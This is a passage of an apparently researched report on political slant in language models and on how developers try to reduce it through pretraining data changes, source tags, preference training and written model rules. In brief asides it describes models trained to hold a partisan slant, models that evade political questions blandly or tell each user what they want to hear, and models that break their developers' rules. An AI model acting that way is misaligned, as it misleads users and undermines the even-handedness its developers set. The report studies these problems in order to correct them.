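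That would explain how Qwen's base model could look neutral on China even though Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to China's government with extra pretraining on scripted news. Their model was also fine-tuned before they tested it, so the two studies did not measure the same stage in the same way.

Post-training does not always make a model more partisan. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models to respond to social media posts by politicians in 23 countries. Post-training raised the share of neutral responses from a Gemma model from 3.1% to 22.1%, but its other effects differed between models.

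Slant depends largely on the choice of data, whether it comes from pretraining or later training. Despite the title of Bladon and Bent's paper, post-training also uses data that someone selected. Their results cannot show whether Alibaba wanted a model that favours China, because the preference could be a side effect of examples the company chose for another purpose, such as making the model more helpful.

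### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could compare the two stages directly by pairing each of several pretraining corpora with each of several post-training sets and testing the resulting models. The corpora should differ in political balance but match in topics, quality and length. One post-training set should teach a model to answer requests without expressing values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes how to build one. Its researchers had a language model label 50,000 example answers, removed those relevant to any of 66 listed values, and kept 19,748 of the rest.

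Log-odds make the results easy to compare. Under the formula for ideal preference training, a fixed reward advantage multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed factor, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The invented scores below show what researchers would find if pretraining and later training both contributed to bias and their effects were additive. Positive scores favour the left.

| Pretraining corpus | Left-leaning post-training | Value-free post-training | Right-leaning post-training |
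|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right-leaning | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Changing the corpus moves the score by 1 point in every column, and switching between the two partisan post-training sets moves it by 2 points in every row. If post-training erased the effect of the corpus, the two rows would match in the partisan columns. If only the corpus affected the score, the columns would match. The effects might also not be additive, for example because a reward model inherited its base model's values and so rewarded different answers in each row.

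Researchers would need to test each model before and after post-training with methods that work at both stages, such as prompts with example answers and pairs of opposing sentences. They should report policy questions and disputes between countries separately, because the source of bias may differ between them. They would also need to repeat the training to measure how much the results vary by chance.

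The main obstacle is the computing time required. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs, for a fairly small model, took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. Two corpora with three runs each would take about 120,000 hours before any post-training. A smaller version of the experiment could start from one partly trained model and vary the text only in the last tenth of pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, changing that last tenth was enough to produce most of the benefit. But text used late in pretraining may have more influence than text used early, so the smaller version could overstate the effect of the corpus.

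## Changing the mix of pretraining text

If part of a model's slant comes from its pretraining text, developers can try to reduce it by changing that text before training. They can give some documents more weight, add or remove documents, edit them, or label them with their source. Researchers have tested most of these methods only on small models, and few of the tests measured political slant.

### Reweighting

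Developers already decide how often a model reads text from each source. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, a guide from the chip company NVIDIA, describe how developers give each source a sampling weight. A developer could use the same method to balance political sides, with the weight for each side set at

weight = target share / current share

Ceron and colleagues labelled 12,790 documents in their Dolma sample left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning, which is 73.4% and 26.6% of the political total. To give each side an equal share, a developer would weight left-leaning documents by 0.5/0.734, or 0.68, and right-leaning documents by 0.5/0.266, or 1.88. In practice, the developer would drop about a third of the left-leaning documents at random, use every right-leaning document once, and repeat 88% of the right-leaning ones. The amount of political text stays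 the same, but each right-leaning document counts 2.75 times as much as a left-leaning one.

A developer who wants to match public opinion instead needs a poll, and the weights then depend on what it finds.

| Target, left to right | Weight, left | Weight, right | Right-leaning document relative to left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 0.55 | 2.25 | 4.1 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.68 | 1.88 | 2.75 |
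| 60 to 40 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.8 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.2 |

The corpus is already close to matching public opinion on an issue where 70% of the public takes the left-wing position. If 40% takes that position on another issue, right-leaning documents need four times the weight of left-leaning ones. No single pair of weights works for both issues, so the developer would have to label documents by topic as well as by leaning.

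The weights also depend on accurate counts. The check based on news outlets gave ratios between 1.5 and 1.9. If Dolma has 1.7 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, weighting for a ratio of 2.75 would overshoot, leaving 62 left-leaning documents for every 100 right-leaning ones.

Giving one side's documents more weight also gives more weight to the sources they come from. In Dolma, the two sides' sources differ only moderately. Among the 25 biggest sources, blogs supplied 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones, while established news outlets supplied 7% and 11%. The difference is much larger in Dolmino, the corpus for late pretraining, where Ceron and colleagues describe the right-leaning text as almost entirely blog posts. Giving the two sides equal weight in Dolmino would mean counting each right-leaning document 3.1 times as much as a left-leaning one.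 The left would still have about 14 times as much text from established news outlets as the right, and the model would train more often on the bloggers' mistakes as well as their opinions.

The developer could balance news and blogs separately, but right-leaning news is so rare in Dolmino that each article would have to count roughly 40 times as much as a left-leaning one. A model trained on the same few articles that often is likely to memorise them.

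Even mild repetition of training text can make a model slightly less accurate. Parmar and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on English text, weighting the sources as evenly as possible without repeating any source more than a set number of times. Average accuracy on standard tests was 67.1% with a limit of one pass through each source, and about 66.5% with a limit of two or four. They had far more text than they could use, so every repeated document took the place of a new one. They did not test for political slant. No published experiment seems to have compared two otherwise identical models, of any size, pretrained with and without political reweighting.

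### Removing text

The best evidence that developers can keep a subject out of a model comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that knew little about biological weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on related biology, then searched the training corpus for documents with at least two of those terms. Their stricter filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main corpus. A milder filter used a classifier to keep the harmless documents in the last stage of training.

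They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When a test scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject. Their scores on general tests hardly changed. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject when trained further on about 300 million tokens about it.

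Ceron and colleagues suggest that developers could do the same with heavily politicised text. There are several reasons to doubt it would work as well.

Filtering may work less well on slant than on knowledge of viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxicity. A tendency to favour one side is probably closer to toxicity, because a model could pick it up from thousands of news reports, reviews and recipes that no filter would flag as political.

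Imperfect filtering would also leave the political balance of the text roughly unchanged. When Ceron and colleagues tested their labelling model on news articles, it labelled 32% of the left-leaning ones and 28% of the right-leaning ones as neutral. If a developer used it to filter political text out of a corpus with 2.75 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and it made the same mistakes, most of the political text would disappear, but the ratio in what remained would be about 3.1 to 1. A model trained on that corpus would have less political text to draw on, and the text would lean left as much as before or slightly more.

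Losing knowledge through filtering matters more in politics than in the biology experiment, where removing knowledge was the goal. People ask chatbots what each party wants and why, and a model trained without committed arguments for or against abortion will struggle to explain either side. The filtered biology models could still use information that researchers put in the prompt, so a web search could supply some of the missing arguments, though the answer would then depend on the slant of the search results.

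Models may also need to be trained on bad text to recognise it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models less likely to write it but worse at identifying it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 projects in which models pretrained on filtered text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. By the same logic, a model trained on little propaganda might be worse at recognising that a user's source is propaganda.

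Filters for heated language can remove good journalism. Parmar and colleagues sorted web pages by subject and found that "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest share of high-quality pages. Most of these pages were news articles on topics such as war and protests, and many also scored as toxic.

The biology experiment shows that removal works for knowledge in a medium-sized model. Whether it reduces political slant is untested even in small ones.

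### Adding text

A developer can also keep the existing documents and add new ones from the side that has fewer. Balancing the Dolma sample would require 8,146 more right-leaning documents (12,790 − 4,644), equal to 2.7% of the sample. This avoids repeating documents and lets the developer choose what to add, such as edited journalism instead of more blog posts.

Some gaps in the training data can only be filled by adding new text. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. When they left out one continent, the model became worse at predicting news from there, and labelling the remaining articles by place did not make up for the loss.

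The experiment by Feng, Park and colleagues is still the most direct evidence that added text can change a model's politics, but they used small models and added the partisan text after ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues got a large effect by adding text during pretraining, but that text was about AI systems, not politics.

The main difficulty is getting the text. Some of it is behind paywalls or on sites that block crawlers, and many languages have little written material. Developers could have a language model write the missing documents, but those documents would probably share the model's slant.

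Training on machine-written documents can also fail to teach a model what the developer intended. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false information and added them late in training, hoping to make their models even more ignorant of the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the subject. They suspect that the papers did not form a coherent set of false beliefs because each was rewritten on its own. Thousands of separately generated opinion pieces might also fail to express a coherent political position.

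### Mirrored copies

Developers can address bias between groups by swapping words to create the missing text, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation. Suppose again that "The manager reached for" continues with "his" in 60 sentences and "her" in 40. The developer copies all 100 sentences and swaps the genders in the copies, which adds 40 with "his" and 60 with "her". The corpus now has 100 of each, so the best prediction for "his" falls from 60% to 50%.

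Swapping gendered words mechanically causes errors. "Her" must become "his" or "him", depending on the grammar, and in languages such as Spanish the adjectives have to change too. Some swapped copies are false, such as those describing a man giving birth or a woman becoming pope. The method also makes every occupation look evenly split between men and women, including those where nine workers in ten are men. Whether this corrects the data or distorts it in a new way depends on the standard of impartiality.

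Most tests of the method have used small models and measured gender stereotypes. The team that built Pythia tried a one-way version in 2023, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones late in pretraining. Stereotyping generally fell in the models tested, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Adding mirrored copies of text, with the party names swapped, is of little use against political slant because parties differ in what they have done and said. Swapping "Democrats" and "Republicans" in a history of US health policy would produce the false claim that Republicans passed the Affordable Care Act. A developer could limit the swaps to sentences that only praise or blame a party, but would first need a reliable way to find them.

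### Rewriting documents

Another approach is to reword a document while keeping its information. A language model might rewrite "The minimum wage is a shameful $7.25" as "The minimum wage is $7.25, which critics consider too low." This keeps the figure and attributes the judgement to critics.

A rewriting model has to decide which words are loaded, which claims need attribution and which are false, so the risk is that one model's judgement affects the whole corpus. Newspapers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a rewriting model may make the same mistake in every document. It could also pass on its own traits through text that doesn't mention them, as the teacher models did in Tang and Yen's experiments.

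In June 2025 Elon Musk said that his company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result, The Decoder reports. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much garbage and that Grok was repeating the views of established media. Four months earlier, an xAI employee had changed Grok's instructions so that it ignored sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised. A similar change to a model used to rewrite training data would affect every document it processed, and readers would have no originals to compare with the new versions.

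### What studies of Grokipedia found

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, is the closest public example of such a rewrite. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and later grew to more than 6 million. Musk, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that Grok examines a source such as a Wikipedia page and works out which parts are true, partly true or false, and what is missing.

Much of the early version of Grokipedia was close to a copy of Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 56% of the articles in its dataset carried Wikipedia's licence. These were on average 90% similar to the originals, and the others were 77% similar. Grokipedia cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were reliable. It cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, neither of which Wikipedia cited.

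Later studies tested Grokipedia's neutrality. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models judged 39% of the Grokipedia articles biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia ones. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased on average, though the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right and more critical of social liberals, while Wikipedia favoured social liberals.

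The percentages depend heavily on the judge, since Claude rated 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is better supported. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. But when they removed the definition for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

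Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean was the average difference between the two. For politicians who had served in Congress, the change from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed the line

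change in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

where the voting score runs from about −1 for the most liberal record to 1 for the most conservative, and a positive change is a move to the right. The change is zero at a score of about −0.3. Grokipedia therefore moved the most liberal Democrats to the left, other Democrats slightly to the right, and Republicans further right. The average Democrat hardly moved, which hides the changes at either end.

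For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The addition is accurate, and it illustrates the study's main weakness, which is that the classifier cannot distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's views at greater length. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters. This fits the favourable treatment of the economic right that Vlahos and colleagues found, but not the harsher treatment of social liberals. Their sample covered many countries, so American politics may be different.

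Grokipedia's upkeep has also been uneven. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, checked 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggested correction for more than three months. By the end of September, Grok had started rechecking pages and processing suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors in November, but also credited Grokipedia with finding obscure details that Wikipedia could use.

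Other AI systems already cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson mention a count of about 356,000 citations by March 2026, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Its articles may also enter future training corpora. But these studies examined the encyclopedia, not a model trained on it. They show that rewriting by a model can add slant to reference text, but they don't test whether a more careful rewrite would reduce slant in a model of any size.

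### Source tags

Instead of changing what a document says, developers can tell the model where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document. If c is this tag, the loss becomes

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the document's own tokens, so the model uses the tag without having to predict it.

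Suppose the training data includes 100 pages about a new dam from a state news site and 100 from independent sites. Of these, 95 of the state pages and 20 of the independent pages call the dam a triumph. Without tags naming the source, the model learns to predict praise 57.5% of the time, unless something else in the text reveals the source. With tags, it can learn to associate each source with its own rate of praise, 95% for the state site and 20% for the others.

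Users don't usually type a web address before a question, and a model trained only on tagged text does worse without tags, so Gao and colleagues left them out for the last 10% of training. A user who asks about the dam without naming a source will get something like the 57.5% blend again. Tags let a developer control the slant, but someone still has to choose which source the model should imitate, and an assistant that always imitates Wikipedia will have Wikipedia's slant.

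Putting a web address before the prompt can strongly affect a model's output. Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely. A model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when given the address of a trivia site, but 53.6% when given that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved some scores. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, which suggests that addresses help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together.

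Gao and colleagues also found that tags made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched one trained without tags while using a third less data, and models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters all improved. But Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce this benefit with the same procedure. When they mixed tagged and untagged text throughout training, web addresses helped, but labels for quality or topic did not speed up learning. The benefit from web addresses appeared when the prompt included five worked examples and largely disappeared without them.

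In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi and colleagues found that training with tags made a model worse at inferring what kind of text it was reading when it had little text to work from. That is a drawback for political questions, which are often a single sentence.

Fan and colleagues also tested a way to strengthen a tag's effect when the model writes. For two possible answers, their formula gives

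new odds = untagged odds × (tagged odds / untagged odds)^γ

With γ at 1, the model follows the tag, and higher values strengthen the tag's effect. The experiments mostly used 1.5. If the untagged odds of praising the dam are 4 to 1 and a tag makes them even at a γ of 1, raising γ to 1.5 changes them to 1 to 2. A developer who tries to cancel a slant this way can therefore end up with the opposite slant.

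Mukherjee and colleagues ran the test closest to political opinion, training models on news articles tagged with their web address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answers depend on the place, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the model's preference shifted towards the right answer for each of two countries. All the models saw the country in the prompt. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained with tags shifted correctly for 24.1% of the pairs, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without them. Its score also rose by 8.4 points on a test of how well models reproduce opinions from different countries. The gains in correct shifts were larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but the researchers lacked the resources to test bigger models. None of these projects measured whether tags reduce left-right slant.

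A web address also identifies the site, not necessarily the author. Most of the copied state text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites, so a tag could attribute a government script to a machinery manufacturer whose site carried it. Khalifa and colleagues use more precise tags in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), giving each document its own identifier so that the model can learn to cite it. To tag copied scripts by author, a developer would have to match each copy to its original, as Waight and colleagues did, and then tag it with the government that wrote it.

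## Curating examples and rewards for even treatment

Developers can also change a model's slant after pretraining, with far less data. A few thousand chosen examples can move a small model to the left or the right. Training a model to treat both sides evenly is harder, because the developer first has to decide what counts as even treatment and how to score it.

### How little data can create a slant

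In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) shifted the political slant of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using a single graphics chip. They collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning ones from Reddit, then used the larger Llama 3 70B to discard posts that were poor or did not fit the intended ideology. For each remaining post, Llama 3 70B wrote a matching instruction, an answer with the desired slant and an answer with the opposite slant. This produced 2,800 preference pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left.

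During training, GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and the ratings moved in the intended direction. They cover only five prompts, one of which appears twice in the published list, but results on the Political Compass Test also moved in the intended direction. Training on political text without instructions worked less well.

One of the pairs shows how a model can learn more from such data than the data's makers intend. The request was to explain how to find credible sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer relied on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one cross-checked several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. A model trained on this pair learns both to favour conservative sources and not to cross-check. A developer who writes pairs to remove a slant can make the same mistake if the preferred answers are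 also longer, vaguer or less accurate than the rejected ones.

### How a change in English spreads

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested whether a slant taught in English appears in other languages. They started with 15 multilingual models and kept the six whose political answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. These models gave much the same answers in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, although public opinion differs between the countries that speak these languages.

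The researchers then trained Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B to agree or disagree with 10,000 sentences from English-language party manifestos, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. The preferred answer was always left-wing in one training set and always right-wing in the other. A model could not succeed by agreeing with everything, because agreement was the preferred answer only half the time.

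Both models moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues tested, in all five languages. They moved further right than left because they had started on the left. After training, the languages differed significantly on only one issue, the welfare state, and only in the right-trained Llama. Lerner and Yvon also found that how well a model predicted different parties' texts was very consistent across languages.

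The change was incomplete in longer answers. When Weeber and colleagues asked the models for opinionated summaries, almost all versions still leaned left, though the right-trained ones leaned least. A developer who checks only agree-or-disagree questions could overestimate how well a correction has worked.

This spread helps a developer who wants to use English data to correct a slant in several languages. It also means that a slant created in English will probably appear in German, and that giving each country its own political balance will be difficult. The result may not extend beyond Western languages with plenty of training text. *Clash of Languages* (2026) covers 11 models and 16 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Swahili, and concludes that political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt.

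### Training for consistency

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to treat the two sides alike in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They were more concerned with differences in tone and effort than with the opinions a model states. In their example, GPT-5.5 declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered criticisms of particular laws and movements, but when asked to criticise Christianity, it listed ten objections to the religion and its institutions.

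Their method, Political Consistency Training, starts with Wikipedia's list of about 1,000 controversial issues. A language model picked out roughly 500 with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics. The researchers then built two sets of 500 prompts:

- The helpfulness prompts are mirrored. They ask how good or how bad something is, and cover positions, policies and people on both the left and the right.
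- The tone prompts are open, in the form "Tell me about" followed by the topic. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, called anchors, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin.

Gemini also judged the answers of Qwen3-14B, the model being trained. For the helpfulness prompts, it scored each answer from 0 to 5. Only scores of 4 and 5 received a positive reward, and a refusal or extreme hedging received −4.

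For the tone prompts, the judge placed each answer on a scale from 1, close to the left anchor, to 5, close to the right one. It also rated how helpful the answer was. The reward is

reward = balance points × helpfulness points

An answer at the midpoint gets 4 points for balance, one slightly to either side gets 2, and one at either end gets 1.

| Answer to a tone prompt | Useless (0 points) | Sits on the fence (1 point) | Helpful (3 points) |
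|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4 points) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slight slant (2 points) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong slant (1 point) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the points were added instead of multiplied, a balanced but useless answer and a helpful but strongly slanted one would both score 4. Multiplying gives the useless answer 0, and it gives a helpful answer with a slight slant a higher score than a balanced but noncommittal one.

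### Why tone and helpfulness both count

If a model is rewarded only for even tone, it can score well by evading every political question in the same bland way. Rewarding only helpfulness lets it score well by agreeing with whatever each prompt suggests, praising capitalism to one user and condemning it to the next, with loaded language both times.

Existing models show the first problem. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the standing instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website. The instructions raised the model's tone score by 11.5 percentage points and lowered its helpfulness score by 11.9.

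The main test used 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. Each model received the same request about both subjects in a pair, for example to argue that each is wrong. Combining the 50 pairs with five wordings and four verdicts (good, bad, right and wrong) gave 1,000 pairs of prompts. GPT-5.5 judged tone by comparing the two answers in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as scare quotes or doubting only one side's claims, and judged helpfulness by scoring each answer separately.

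| Model | Tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The small trained model beat every leading model in the study on both averages. Two of the five test wordings closely resemble the training prompts, which could have inflated its scores. But its average tone score on the other three wordings rose from 23% to 59%, so the improvement extended beyond familiar requests. On two of those three, Grok 4.1 Fast had a better tone score.

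The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is misleading because the measure is an average of helpfulness that doesn't compare the two sides. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helped with every left-wing subject and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped with every subject.

### Whether the midpoint is neutral

The training defines balance as the midpoint between two answers that Gemini wrote, one left-wing and one right-wing. Suppose that on an ideal scale, where 0 is neutral, the left-wing answer is at −4 and the right-wing answer is at +8. The midpoint is +2, so training would reward a slight right-wing slant as balanced.

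Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a lopsided pair of anchors would pass its slant on to the model, and they checked for this before choosing Gemini. A judge found that 97.6% of Gemini's pairs differed clearly enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 also refused or reversed the right-wing spin in 1.9% of cases, mostly on race and identity, but never did so with the left-wing spin. However, the check measured only whether the two anchors differed and leaned in the intended directions, not whether they were equally far from neutral, so it would have passed the pair at −4 and +8.

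The judges are also language models, which may have their own slants. The researchers used different models for training and testing, and repeated the test with three more judges. The trained model scored highest on tone and helpfulness with all four judges, and its tone score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5%. On the combined score, only first and last place stayed the same across judges, although the researchers write that the ranking of models was preserved. GPT-5.5 came second when it was the judge and fifth when Gemini was. Agreement between the judges also can't rule out a slant they all share.

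Better evidence comes from tests that differ more from the training. On Anthropic's public set of paired prompts, which compares the help given to each side, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%. Another test measured how the model valued people's lives, based on its choices between outcomes for different numbers of people. Before training, the values it placed on people with various political views differed from the value it placed on moderates by a factor of about 28 on average. Afterwards the factor was about 5. In choices between US policies, the model moved about a third of the way from the Democratic side towards the centre of the scale, although the training had targeted tone rather than policy.

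That last result may not be an improvement. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the view most people would agree on, and suggest that developers could aim instead for the views of a representative citizens' assembly.

The midpoint can also be factually wrong. If one anchor on climate change stresses the evidence for human-caused warming and the other stresses doubts about it, an answer halfway between them would understate what scientists know. The researchers reply that the method changes only how a model handles contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone. Their list of techniques includes giving a fringe view equal weight, so a careful judge could penalise that. But the reward has no separate term for accuracy, and the midpoint still gets the highest balance score.

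### Written rules as curation

Developers also curate through written rules about what makes a good answer, which determine the examples they use and the answers they reward. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users and other developers can change only with an explicit instruction. A model whose answers shift to the right merely because the user sounds conservative would break this rule. OpenAI also promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own standing instructions in products such as ChatGPT. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists other OpenAI rules, including presenting perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum and not helping with targeted political manipulation.

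Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, in which it asks Claude to use neutral terms, avoid volunteering political opinions and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge penalises the same evasion. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of the political defaults.

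To turn a rule into training data, a developer can have a model write requests that test the rule, then write several answers to each request. A grader, usually another model, ranks the answers by how well they follow the rule. The developer then uses the best answers as fine-tuning examples, or pairs better and worse answers as preference data. Anthropic uses its constitution to create example data and rank responses, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

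Anthropic has also rewarded answers that fit written character traits since early 2024. Under one trait, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Under another, it avoids rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. The second trait is hard to reconcile with making the best case for a viewpoint on request, since a good persuasive essay may change someone's mind. Which rule Claude follows when they conflict depends on the examples and the grader, neither of which is public.

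In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises Anthropic for explaining little about how it uses the constitution in training. Anthropic says in the constitution that it may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely.

A model that applies the rules can introduce its own bias. OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to its Model Spec, so it could compare the rankings with people's preferences. The company warns that the results depend on which model does the ranking, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

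Models don't always follow the rules their developers write for them. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may learn the right answer for the wrong reason. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on three companies' rules. GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions.

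Developers' own recent results look much better. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. In October, the company reported 99% for its newer models. But when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired prompts, Opus 4.7 scored 90%, and on their own measure of tone it scored only 39.3%. A model can give both sides similar help and still describe them in different language. Phan and colleagues also found no steady improvement across releases, with GPT-5 getting a combined score of 64.7% and the later GPT-5.5 getting 57.2%.

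### A labelling guide for one pair of prompts

A labelling guide could avoid rewarding false symmetry by having labellers sort claims before they compare answers. Suppose a model answers two mirrored requests, "Argue that Congress was wrong not to raise the minimum wage to $15 in 2019" and "Argue that Congress was right not to raise the minimum wage to $15 in 2019." Labellers then mark every claim in the answers as settled, disputed or a matter of values. These three labels are enough to decide how to treat each claim, although they merge some of the six kinds of statement described earlier.

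| Claim in the draft | Answer | Label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The federal minimum was $7.25 an hour." | Wrong not to | Settled, true | State it plainly |
| "The federal minimum was already $12 an hour." | Right not to | Settled, false | Correct it to $7.25 |
| "A rise would not have cost jobs." | Wrong not to | Disputed | Give the evidence and note that economists disagree |
| "A rise would have cost many low-paid workers their jobs." | Right not to | Disputed | Give the evidence and note that economists disagree |
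| "Paying anyone less than $15 is unjust." | Wrong not to | Values | Attribute it to supporters of the rise |
| "The state should not ban a wage that both sides accept." | Right not to | Values | Attribute it to opponents of the rise |

The correction weakens only the second answer, and the guide should not weaken the first to compensate. Equal treatment means applying the same rule to claims with the same label, so the two answers can end up unequally strong. The disputed claims, however, need matching treatment. The pair fails if one answer says that economists disagree about job losses and the other presents its view as certain.

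Too many qualifications would make the answers less useful, because each user asked for one side's case. The guide could limit the note about disagreement to a single clause and let one attribution cover several value judgements in a row.

Sorting the claims is the step most open to bias. Survey respondents often labelled facts they disliked as opinions, so labellers from both parties should sort the claims independently. A majority vote would let the larger group decide what counts as settled. The labelling guide could instead require a source, such as an official statistic, to mark a claim as settled, and credible studies on both sides to mark it as disputed. Someone still has to judge which studies are credible, but others can check written reasons for that judgement more easily than they can check a vote.

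The developer can then use each draft and its corrected version as a preference pair. The two versions differ mainly in the faults the guide covers, so the model is less likely to learn something unintended, as it could from the pair about news sources.

The same labels could improve a reward like Phan and colleagues'. Under their scheme, the draft with the $12 figure could get the full 2 points for helpfulness if the judge missed the error. A developer could instead give −4, the penalty for a refusal, to any answer that makes a false claim about a settled matter, and have the tone judge compare only the disputed claims and the value judgements. This combination is untested, and its results would depend on the accuracy of the labels.
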